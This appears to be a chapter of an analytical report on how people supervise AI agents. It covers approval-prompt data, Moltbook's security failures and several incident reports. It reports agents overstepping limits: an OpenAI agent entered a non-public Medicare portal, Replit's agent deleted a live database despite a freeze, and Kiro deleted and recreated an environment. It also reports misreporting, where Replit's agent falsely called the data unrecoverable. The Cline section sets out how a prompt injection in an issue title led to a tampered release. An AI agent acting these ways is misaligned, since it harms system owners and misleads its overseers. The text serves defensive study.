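For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Practitioners were fairly comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access, but more reluctant to allow destructive actions, access to sensitive data or anything outside the task. They also said that time pressure and trust affected how closely they checked. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

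### What experienced users do

Anthropic has published usage records for Claude Code, its programming agent. When Anthropic collected the first set, the agent asked for approval of each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

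Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to monitoring the work.

That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that someone is watching for danger. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about a dangerous action, though some corrections may have prevented one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users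 left more than 90% of the agent's steps uninterrupted. Many of those steps may have needed no interruption, since half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

The two averages also don't show whether the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data on experience cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day.

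Interrupting works best when a mistake is reversible. Programmers can test code and restore an earlier version, but they can't recall a sent email. In a separate sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but a person monitoring an agent has to spot each of these before it happens.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. At some point, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips prompts.

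Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 9,990, or 99.9%, which is more than real users approve. The table compares three imperfect reviewers who each reject 300 of the 10,000 prompts.

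| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts rejected | Safe prompts rejected | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but overcautious | 10 | 290 | 97% | 100% |
| Rejects at random | 0.3 on average | 299.7 on average | 97% | 3% |
| Rejects only harmless oddities | 0 | 300 | 97% | 0% |

All three have the same approval rate, but the first stops every dangerous action and the third stops none. The detection rate, the share of dangerous prompts that a reviewer rejects, is therefore a better measure of whether the checking works. It isn't enough on its own, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100% and get no work done.

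The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic treats this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and unsuitable plans are probably far more common than dangerous commands.

### The test with dangerous commands

To measure whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

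Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who rejected 3% of prompts at random, the same rate as ordinary users, would catch 3% of the dangerous commands. This suggests that testers did little better than chance late in a session, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic does not report how often they rejected safe commands.

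Fatigue is a natural explanation for the fall, but a change in the mix of testers could also explain it. Anthropic doesn't state whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who clicked quickly also saw more prompts before the dangerous one, the later results would include a larger share of careless testers.

The testers also had less to lose than someone working on their own files, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Real users may face subtler commands after months of harmless prompts.

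A low detection rate shows that the prompts give little protection. As with the wrong bookings, whether ignoring the prompts means trusting the agent too much depends on how common dangerous commands are and how much harm they would do. Anthropic does not publish the real proportion of dangerous prompts.

A rate of 13.6% is also well below the one-third or more needed to contain the outbreak in the earlier example with *R* = 1.5. Low detection matters less for discovering a correlated failure. If a faulty update showed the same dangerous command to 20 people, and each had an independent 13.6% chance of catching it, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one did. That person could alert the provider, but on average about 17 of the 20 would have approved the command.

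### A company that wanted fewer prompts

Anthropic published the August figures to explain why Claude Code's default would change from asking for approval of each action to relying on an automated check. The company reports that the check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It also says that business customers who use the check submit about 25% more code changes, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The post does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous they looked.

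Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Because people could choose how to supervise their agents, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

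In its February post, Anthropic treated automatic approval as part of a shift to active monitoring, and advised against rules that require a person to approve every action. In its August post, it instead treated frequent approval as a habit that lets dangerous actions through. Both views favour fewer approval prompts, but neither post reports how often people who monitor an agent stop a dangerous action in time. In October, the company said it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps, although the August data come only from Claude Code.

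The low detection rate should be taken seriously despite the company's interest, because the prompts were the company's own safeguard and independent experiments such as HAT-Lab also found that people let many problems through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated agent started actions that went beyond the user's request. It reports that the 113 participants explicitly approved most of these actions when asked, and that rules they wrote in advance blocked even less overreach than asking them to approve each action.

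### Stated caution and observed behaviour

After their sessions, the students gave an average of 4.60 out of 5 to a statement that they preferred to approve important actions. Many Claude Code users could approve their agent's actions but turned that option off. The groups differed partly because the students were new to agents, while experienced programmers may have had good reason to trust theirs. Someone can also want to approve important actions but ignore frequent prompts about trivial ones.

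The disagreement is harder to explain for dangerous commands. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that destructive actions were among their firmer limits, but 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a command that the company considered clearly dangerous. The practitioners and testers were different people, and the testers may have had the same limits but not noticed when a command crossed them.

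Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about both code and actions, which avoids the problem of comparing different groups. They found that careful reviewers of code often approve actions without much scrutiny, which suggests that caution in one part of the work doesn't reliably carry over to another. But the developers reported their own habits, and someone who approves prompts by reflex may not remember how many they didn't read.

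## Observation of Moltbook, a social network for agents

Surveys and usage records mostly describe one person using one agent. In early 2026, researchers could also watch many people's agents write to one another on Moltbook, a public forum. Unlike the agents in Microsoft's test, these belonged to strangers, and some could access their owners' email and files.

### How agents joined

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities, but only agents are supposed to take part while people watch. Schlicht said he had an AI system write all the code. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the software used in *Agents of Chaos*, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had first published two months earlier.

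To register an agent, its owner sent it a link to a page of instructions. The agent downloaded further instruction files, created an account and sent the owner a link, and the owner confirmed ownership with a post on X. The computer scientist Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that one of these instructions was to fetch a file from Moltbook's website at intervals of at least four hours and follow it. He warned that users had to hope the site's owner would never betray them and nobody would break into the site. A security notice on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, gives a similar warning about the Moltbook add-on.

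An attacker who changed that file would not have needed to trick the agents, since their owners had already told them to obey it. Within hours, the change would have reached every agent that kept to the schedule, causing a correlated failure.

The agents could have done real damage. Willison reports that some people bought a separate computer for OpenClaw to protect their main one, but still connected OpenClaw to their private email and data. One agent posted that its owner had given it remote control of his phone. Another OpenClaw agent negotiated with several car dealers by email and bought its owner a car. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents on the forum also worked as personal assistants and programming tools, so an agent that picked up a harmful instruction on Moltbook might have acted on it elsewhere.

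### How many agents there were

Moltbook's home page gave its number of agents as 32,912 on 30 January and as 1.5 million soon afterwards. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cybersecurity company Wiz, which gained access to the site's database, found that the 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners. Anyone could register millions of agents with a short program, because the site set no limit.

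| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents, about 31 January | 1.5 million |
| Human owners at that time | about 17,000 |
| Registered agents, later in February | more than 2.8 million |
| Agents found in posts and comments, 27 January to 29 March | 175,036 |
| Agents with a verified owner, June | 206,839 |

Wiz's figures give an average of 88 agents per owner, but this is probably misleading. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of the site's accounts and their interactions, links 2,328 agents to Schlicht's own X account, which he used for maintenance and testing. It links no more than four to any other X account. If that pattern held across the site, 17,000 owners would account for at most about 70,000 agents. Most of the 1.5 million agents were probably empty registrations that no owner ever claimed.

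The number of active agents is more useful than the number registered. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 active agents in 61 days of data, about 6% of the registered total. The dataset lacks about a fifth of the comments, so the count may leave out some agents that commented only occasionally.

### Spam and attempted attacks

*When Agents Talk* (2026) identified two apparent spam campaigns, both on 31 January, from accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman. Together they produced 7,179 hostile, manipulative or deceptive posts, more than twice the 3,130 that the home page had shown in total the day before. Two accounts could therefore swamp the network in a day while it was young. By late March the site had 2.4 million posts, and the campaigns made up only 0.3% of them.

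Other posts were attempts to make agents install malicious software or misuse their login details. One advertised free access to an Anthropic model as a gift to all agents. It is unclear what share of posts were such attacks. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study by Manik in which 18.4% of posts contained language that prompts action, but that figure presumably includes honest advice, such as a guide to controlling a phone.

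Heavy posting does not prove that an account is run by an autonomous agent. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. No person could type at that rate for two weeks, but a simple script could keep it up without any language model choosing what to do.

### Did the agents influence one another?

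If agents post without interacting with each other, a harmful message is unlikely to spread (*p* in the spread formula is low). The evidence on whether they interact is mixed.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found signs that they influenced one another. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts then drifted away from the character in their profiles. They adopted the habits of each community and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread made conflict in later replies more likely, although agents usually left a quarrel instead of escalating it.

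These patterns could have other causes. A divisive topic may attract hostile posts early and late in a thread. An owner who sees that a post is popular may tell the agent to write more. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that reply links show only an association.

The same caution applies to *MoltGraph*'s conclusion that comments often trigger rapid action by other agents. In one community, comments by each of three agents were followed by comments from others 97.32% of the time. But the three percentages are identical, which suggests that these agents commented on many of the same posts, where others may have been about to comment anyway. The average wait for the first follow-up also ranged from 26 minutes to almost two and a half hours, which is not especially rapid for software.

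Other studies found that agents had little influence on one another. *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) cites work in which agents interacted often but barely learned from one another, and a few central accounts broadcast to many others that seldom replied. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes research that traced agents' behaviour mainly to a file where the owner sets the agent's personality, and much less to feedback from other agents. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) also found owners' traits in their agents' behaviour, which is some evidence that agents with different users behave differently.

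The two sets of findings may be compatible. When an agent replies to a thread, its model reads the thread, so an angry thread can produce an angry reply. The agent starts its next session from its stored files, so the thread has no further effect unless the agent saved something from it. But some owners let their agents edit the personality file, and if an agent copies a hostile message into that file, the message can keep affecting the agent. This happened in Microsoft's test when an agent added an attacker's text to its standing instructions.

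### The open database

On 31 January, researchers at Wiz looked through the code that Moltbook's website sends to every visitor and found a key to its database. Such a key is normally harmless because the database has separate rules about what each visitor may see. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read the data and change posts. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

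The database held access tokens, which are passwords for software, for all 1.5 million registered agents. An attacker with a token could post and send messages as that agent, but the token did not give control of the owner's computer. The researchers also found about 35,000 email addresses. Of these, 29,631 belonged to people who had signed up for early access to another product. *‘Moltbook’ social media site for AI agents had big security hole* (Reuters) puts the number of owners' addresses at more than 6,000.

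There were also 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which a thief could have used at the account holders' expense. A fault at one small company had therefore exposed accounts at OpenAI, whose own security had not failed.

The ability to change posts was probably the greatest danger. Wiz edited a live post to prove it could, and points out that an attacker could have inserted prompt injections for thousands of agents to read. The attacker might have needed to alter only a few popular posts, since the top 10% of posts received about 97% of upvotes, according to research cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*.

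Moltbook closed the last gap three hours and twelve minutes after Wiz first made contact. This was fast, but if agents visited every four hours at evenly spread times, about 80% would have visited in that period. Wiz does not report that any attacker used the access, or that the access extended to the file of regular instructions, which would have been a more direct way to command the agents.

### Malicious add-ons

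OpenClaw users can extend their agents with add-ons, called skills, which contain written instructions and sometimes programs. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that an add-on has the same permissions as the agent. A malicious add-on can therefore use any account the agent is logged in to.

The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 add-ons then on ClawHub and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. Many posed as tools for cryptocurrency or YouTube and told the user to install an extra program first. That program stole passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 add-ons, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, or about 8%. Unit 42 cites an early estimate by another security company, Bitdefender, that about 17% of the add-ons it analysed were malicious.

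These percentages don't show how many people installed a malicious add-on. They are also a poor guide to the number of attackers, because 335 of the first 341 appeared to come from a single campaign. Koi has an interest in the problem because it sells protection against such software, but it published the names of the add-ons, so others can check its count.

The danger came from a shared marketplace for add-ons, where one attacker could reach users who had no connection with one another. The add-ons did not spread from agent to agent.

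### Posts that looked like signs of inner life

Agents on Moltbook wrote about whether they were conscious, complained about their owners and founded a lobster-themed religion. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had recently seen, and noted that agents were discussing how to speak privately. Some observers concluded that the agents were conspiring against their makers.

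Willison gave The New York Times a simpler explanation. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about rebellious machines, so agents that prompt one another on a forum for machines are likely to produce more of it. A post can also describe a technical fault as if it were an experience. One agent wrote that it knew how the PlayStation 2's copy protection worked, but that "something goes wrong with my output" when it tried to explain. Willison thought the agent had probably run into Anthropic's content filter.

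People could also write the posts themselves. Wiz found that anyone could publish as an agent with a simple web request, and a journalist at Wired did so. Reporters linked several prominent accounts to people who had something to promote. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but its evidence doesn't show how many posts people wrote or prompted, because an owner with 50 agents may leave all of them to post on their own.

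*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses timing to try to separate posts that agents make on their own from posts that people prompt. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. The study divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average. If the gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the result is about 0.2. If they are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, it is about 1.4, and the study treats values above 1 as a sign of human involvement. The method can be wrong in both directions, since a person can schedule posts written in advance and an agent may post irregularly because its computer was off.

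Doubts about the posts could easily have distracted people from the security faults. Fortune (2026) wrote that the finding about human operators could "puncture the mythos" around Moltbook, but reported that researchers considered the security problem more serious. Karpathy later called the site a dumpster fire and warned people not to run the software on their computers, so at least some prominent commentators changed their minds because of the security faults. It is harder to know what the wider public concluded.

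Moltbook posed security risks even if its posts were a hoax. The database exposed owners' data regardless of who wrote the posts. If people can pose as agents, attackers can too, which makes it easier to plant harmful instructions where real agents will read them.

### What happened next

After the flaw became public, Moltbook went offline for a time and replaced all the agents' tokens. In February, it added a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person, to keep people from posting. A person can still get past it by giving the puzzle to a model. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that activity surged in the second week and then declined.

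Meta bought Moltbook in March, and the site was still running in the summer. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* reports that Meta was interested in Moltbook's registry, which ties verified agents to human owners. Such a registry could make false accounts rarer, but it would also be another shared system that many agents depend on.

OpenClaw continued after the excitement faded. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and announced a foundation to look after the software. In March, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks. The foundation released version 2.0 in August, but the isolated mode for running untrusted code is still off by default.

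### Lessons for other networks

The most reliable findings from Moltbook are about people and attackers. Owners connected agents that could access private data to a site that was only days old, and let the site send those agents new instructions. Spammers arrived within the first week. These findings hold whether agents or people wrote the posts, and the same behaviour could recur wherever a new service for agents quickly becomes popular.

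Findings about the agents' behaviour are harder to apply elsewhere. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several accounts and that people may imitate agents. Its results therefore describe the platform, not independent agents. Observers also saw only what agents posted. If an agent read a malicious post and then sent its owner's files to a stranger, the forum might not have shown it.

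The agents on Moltbook also had little reason to act on one another's messages, because they could ignore every post and still do their jobs. A hotel's agent that receives a booking has to act on the date in it, so the agents' weak influence on one another on Moltbook is not good evidence that a wrong date would stop at the hotel's agent.

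## Incident reports: failures that reached other people's systems

Incident reports can cover actions that observers of Moltbook could not see, because the companies involved have logs of their own systems. The failures are also real, so there was no experimenter who could have made the attack too easy. However, many of the people who write these reports have a reputation to protect or a product to sell, and they choose what to publish.

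### How a bug report led to a tampered release

Cline is an open-source programming agent with more than five million installations. On 17 February 2026, someone published a tampered version that also installed OpenClaw, the software behind most of the agents on Moltbook. The failure had begun eight weeks earlier with a different agent that Cline's developers had set up to sort bug reports.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Rizwan gave Cline's account two weeks later in *Post-mortem* (2026).

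Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, they added an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to read each new issue and write a first response. The software copied the issue's title into the agent's instructions, and the agent could run commands on a temporary computer. A stranger could therefore run commands there too by putting instructions in the title, a technique called prompt injection. The developers had relied on the agent to distinguish bug reports from instructions. Khan recommended that they limit it to reading files and using a few GitHub functions, which would have left an attacker little to exploit.

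The agent had no permission to change Cline's code or publish a release. But GitHub keeps a shared store of files that automated jobs can reuse to save time, and the job that published Cline's nightly test version used files from this store without checking them. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could replace those files, and the release job would then run the attacker's code. In November 2025, GitHub had changed how it clears old files, which cut the time needed for such a swap from as much as a day to minutes. Building each release from fresh files would have blocked this step and added a few minutes to each release.

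The release job held access tokens for three marketplaces. Cline's developers used these tokens to publish test versions, but anyone who held them could publish ordinary releases too. Two of the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and the third, npm, can tie it to a package, but Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release. If Cline had published its test versions under a separate name with separate tokens, a thief who stole those tokens could have tampered only with the test versions.

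Khan reported the weakness privately to Cline on 1 January. He tried to reach the company again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes of publication. If somebody had read the first report and acted as quickly, the weakness would have been gone by early January.

Cline's team then replaced its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm. They checked npm's management page, which listed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline tokens, and he passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens. The team showed automation bias by trusting npm's page, although the page was not an AI system. Trying the old token would have revealed the mistake, and Rizwan reports that Cline now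 requires this kind of test.

A week later, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes from the previous version were the version number and an added step that installed OpenClaw. Users' computers accepted the package because it came from the official source under Cline's name. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes, but Cline took almost eight hours to publish a clean version, and users downloaded the tampered one about 4,000 times. If those downloads came at a steady rate, only about 120 happened before StepSecurity's warning. Setting computers to wait a day before installing any new version would also have protected users, but it would delay urgent fixes.

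Cline has since stopped using long-lived tokens for npm and publishes there only through an automated job that records where each release came from. This change would have made a stolen token useless on 17 February. It might not stop an attacker who is already running code inside the release job, so Cline also stopped using the shared store for jobs that handle publishing credentials.

### How much harm the release did

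LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its title from a blog post about the case. The 4,000 figure refers to downloads, and one company's build system may download the same package many times, so the number of machines was probably lower.

Accounts also differ on how dangerous the extra software was. StepSecurity called it a persistent backdoor, because OpenClaw can run in the background and remain after the user removes Cline. But *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports that the tampered release did not start OpenClaw's background service and that the overall impact was low. A reader on LWN commented that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a language model. On this evidence, "backdoor" is a better description of what the attacker could have installed than of what most users got.

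The harm could easily have been greater. Someone who can add an installation step can use it to install password-stealing software, as attackers did with OpenClaw add-ons. The weakness also exposed the tokens for Cline's code editor extension, which many developers allow to update automatically. Cline had correctly replaced those tokens on 9 February. Users of the command-line program had no such protection, and they avoided worse harm because the attacker chose a fairly harmless package.

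### What is known about the attacker

Khan demonstrated only the start of the attack. In his own copy of Cline's repository, the sorting agent ran the planted command in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He inferred the later steps from Cline's public settings and his earlier research, and does not claim to have taken Cline's tokens.

Somebody certainly used a working npm token on 17 February, but what happened before that is less certain. Khan found that some of Cline's release jobs had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February, leaving traces like those of a tool he had released publicly. He thought the sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it.

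A later forensic investigation, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, found stronger evidence. It identifies an issue opened on 28 January, 27 days after Khan's first report, with a title that closely matched the text from his test. The issue contained an instruction for the agent to install a package that would fetch a further file. The date fits the failed release jobs that followed. But someone has deleted that file, so its contents are unknown, and the theft of the token remains an inference. Rizwan likewise says only that an attacker could take the route from the agent to the token.

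The same investigation concludes that the attacker copied Khan's test from a public page before Khan published his article. If so, the attacker got a working method from Khan's research while Cline was leaving Khan's reports unanswered. Different people may have stolen the token and published the tampered release.

Only one agent misread text in this case, and ordinary software spread the failure from there. One tampered package reached thousands of computers directly, as a post on a broadcast channel would. Investigators have not reported that any of the new copies of OpenClaw passed anything on, so *R* in the spread formula fell to zero after that step.

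### A deleted database at Replit

An agent can also destroy data even when no attacker is involved. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the application's live database although he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced a separation between test and live databases.

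Lemkin's instruction was only more text for the model to process, so nothing prevented the agent from disregarding it. A separate test database would have kept the agent away from the live data. The agent's false report that the data was permanently lost could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might have abandoned recoverable data. *Agents of Chaos* describes a similar case, in which an agent reported deleting an email that was still in the mailbox.

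The failure harmed only the customer who used the agent. If other businesses' agents had depended on the database, they would have lost access to it too.

### The outage at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to many other companies. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, make changes to a system that customers use. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". One of the newspaper's sources, quoted by PC Gamer, said engineers had let the agent fix a problem without their intervention.

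Amazon objected that the cause was user error (misconfigured access controls), not AI. It said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. The Decoder adds that the region was in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, because the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

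Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made the same error, in this case an agent made it. Both points are reasonable, because the permissions determined how much damage anyone using the engineer's access could do, and the agent took the action that caused the damage. To find out whether agents make such outages more likely, we'd need to know how often engineers with the same permissions delete a live system when they try to repair it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

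Both sides also have weaknesses as sources. Amazon sells Kiro, and it publicly called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and Amazon never published its internal report. The newspaper also described a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although it had earlier said that a second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's two statements could both be true if the second incident involved an internal system.

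Amazon responded by requiring a colleague to review requests for access to live systems. This addresses both explanations, since a reviewer could notice that an engineer's permissions are too broad or that an agent's plan is destructive. It works only if the reviewer reads the request properly, and people often failed to do this in the experiments on permission prompts.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was working for OpenAI itself, which was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products.

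OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the incident and apologises for it, and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the details. The agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty finding the answer. It then found a way into the non-public part of the portal, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

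Nobody had told the agent to break in. According to OpenAI, it was still looking for the spending figure when it searched the portal's files. Jha and colleagues saw the same kind of persistence in their tests, and the Medicare case is evidence that it can also happen on someone else's live system.

The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records, and the portal was an old, separate system for aggregate statistics. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

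Notification took far longer than the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
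| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts first is reasonable, but the company could have sent a provisional warning in August. It eventually wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The government then took another nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. Government systems had also failed to detect the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out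 why.

The published accounts changed over time. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but it later said the agent had retrieved some. Marles first described the agent's contact with three other Australian websites as "entirely normal". OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early accounts of such incidents are therefore best treated as provisional, even when the people giving them have no obvious wish to mislead.

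OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion during a review it began after an incident in July 2026. In that incident, agents under test, not agents serving users, reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since replaced live Internet access in the research environments concerned with stored copies of web pages. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and called staff to review it urgently, but there is no published test that would let outsiders check this.

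### Reach, duration and what ended each case

| Case | Reach | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | About 4,000 downloads of one package | About 8 hours | Cline published a clean version and revoked the token |
| Replit | One customer's live database | Until the customer restored it | The customer tried a recovery that the agent had called impossible |
| Amazon | One service in one of 39 regions | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times | Amazon restored the service but has not explained how |
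| Medicare | One statistics portal, with some activity on three other agencies' sites | Unnoticed for nearly eight weeks | Nobody intervened at the time |

The durations in the table measure different things. Cline's tampered release was available for about eight hours, but the weakness behind it had been open for 50 days before Cline removed the sorting agent. The Medicare intrusion took place early one morning but went undetected for a long time. Operators can clean up affected systems, as in the *AgentWorm* projection, only if they know something is wrong. StepSecurity's automatic monitoring found the tampered package in 14 minutes because it checked public releases for unexpected changes. Nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia noticed the Medicare intrusion while it was happening.

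All four agents could do more than their tasks required. Cline's agent, which sorted bug reports, could run commands, and Replit's could delete a live database during a freeze on changes. Amazon attributed its incident to the engineer's excessive permissions. OpenAI's agent needed to read published statistics, but its Internet connection also let it send requests that opened non-public files. Narrower access would have prevented or reduced the harm in each case, even if the model had behaved the same way.

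Over-trust is harder to establish. Cline's developers clearly relied too much on an agent that followed instructions from strangers, and later on a page that listed no active tokens. Amazon's engineers may have trusted Kiro too much, or may not have known how much it could delete. In Australia, the problem was more a lack of supervision than misplaced confidence in an agent's report. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age, too many for staff to read as they happened.

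These incidents are better evidence for the danger of broad permissions and shared software than for cascades through messages between agents, because none of them involved one principal's agent passing a mistake to another's, as happens in the example of the wrong date. The Cline case comes closest to such a cascade because it involved several agents, but the agent that sorted bug reports never communicated with the copies of OpenClaw on users' computers.

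### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Each case became public in a different way. Cline's code and releases were open to outsiders, so Khan and others could trace what had happened. Lemkin wrote about his own database. The Amazon outage became widely known because people spoke to a newspaper. The Medicare intrusion became known because OpenAI searched its old records and eventually told the agency. A similar failure might never become known if it happened inside a company with private code and no one there spoke about it.

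Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that AI companies could choose whether to disclose intrusions by AI agents in Australia. The government has since accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting mandatory and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Police records would not make up for the missing disclosures. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police did not open an investigation into the Medicare case because nobody had formally reported a crime.

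Hidden incidents make the known total too low, but publicity can also make AI incidents look more common or more serious than they are. Interest in AI draws more attention to minor incidents than similar failures of ordinary software receive. GeekWire notes that the Financial Times story spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a site that ranks technology news. An outage of one spending tool in one region would probably have attracted little notice if an engineer had typed the command by hand.

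A rising count may therefore reflect better searching. A count of June's incidents made in July would have missed the Medicare case, which OpenAI had not yet found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions other intrusions by models from Anthropic and Google, and the Anthropic ones were also discovered afterwards. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know how many runs went without incident. If one run in 100 million led to an intrusion, a billion runs would still produce about ten.

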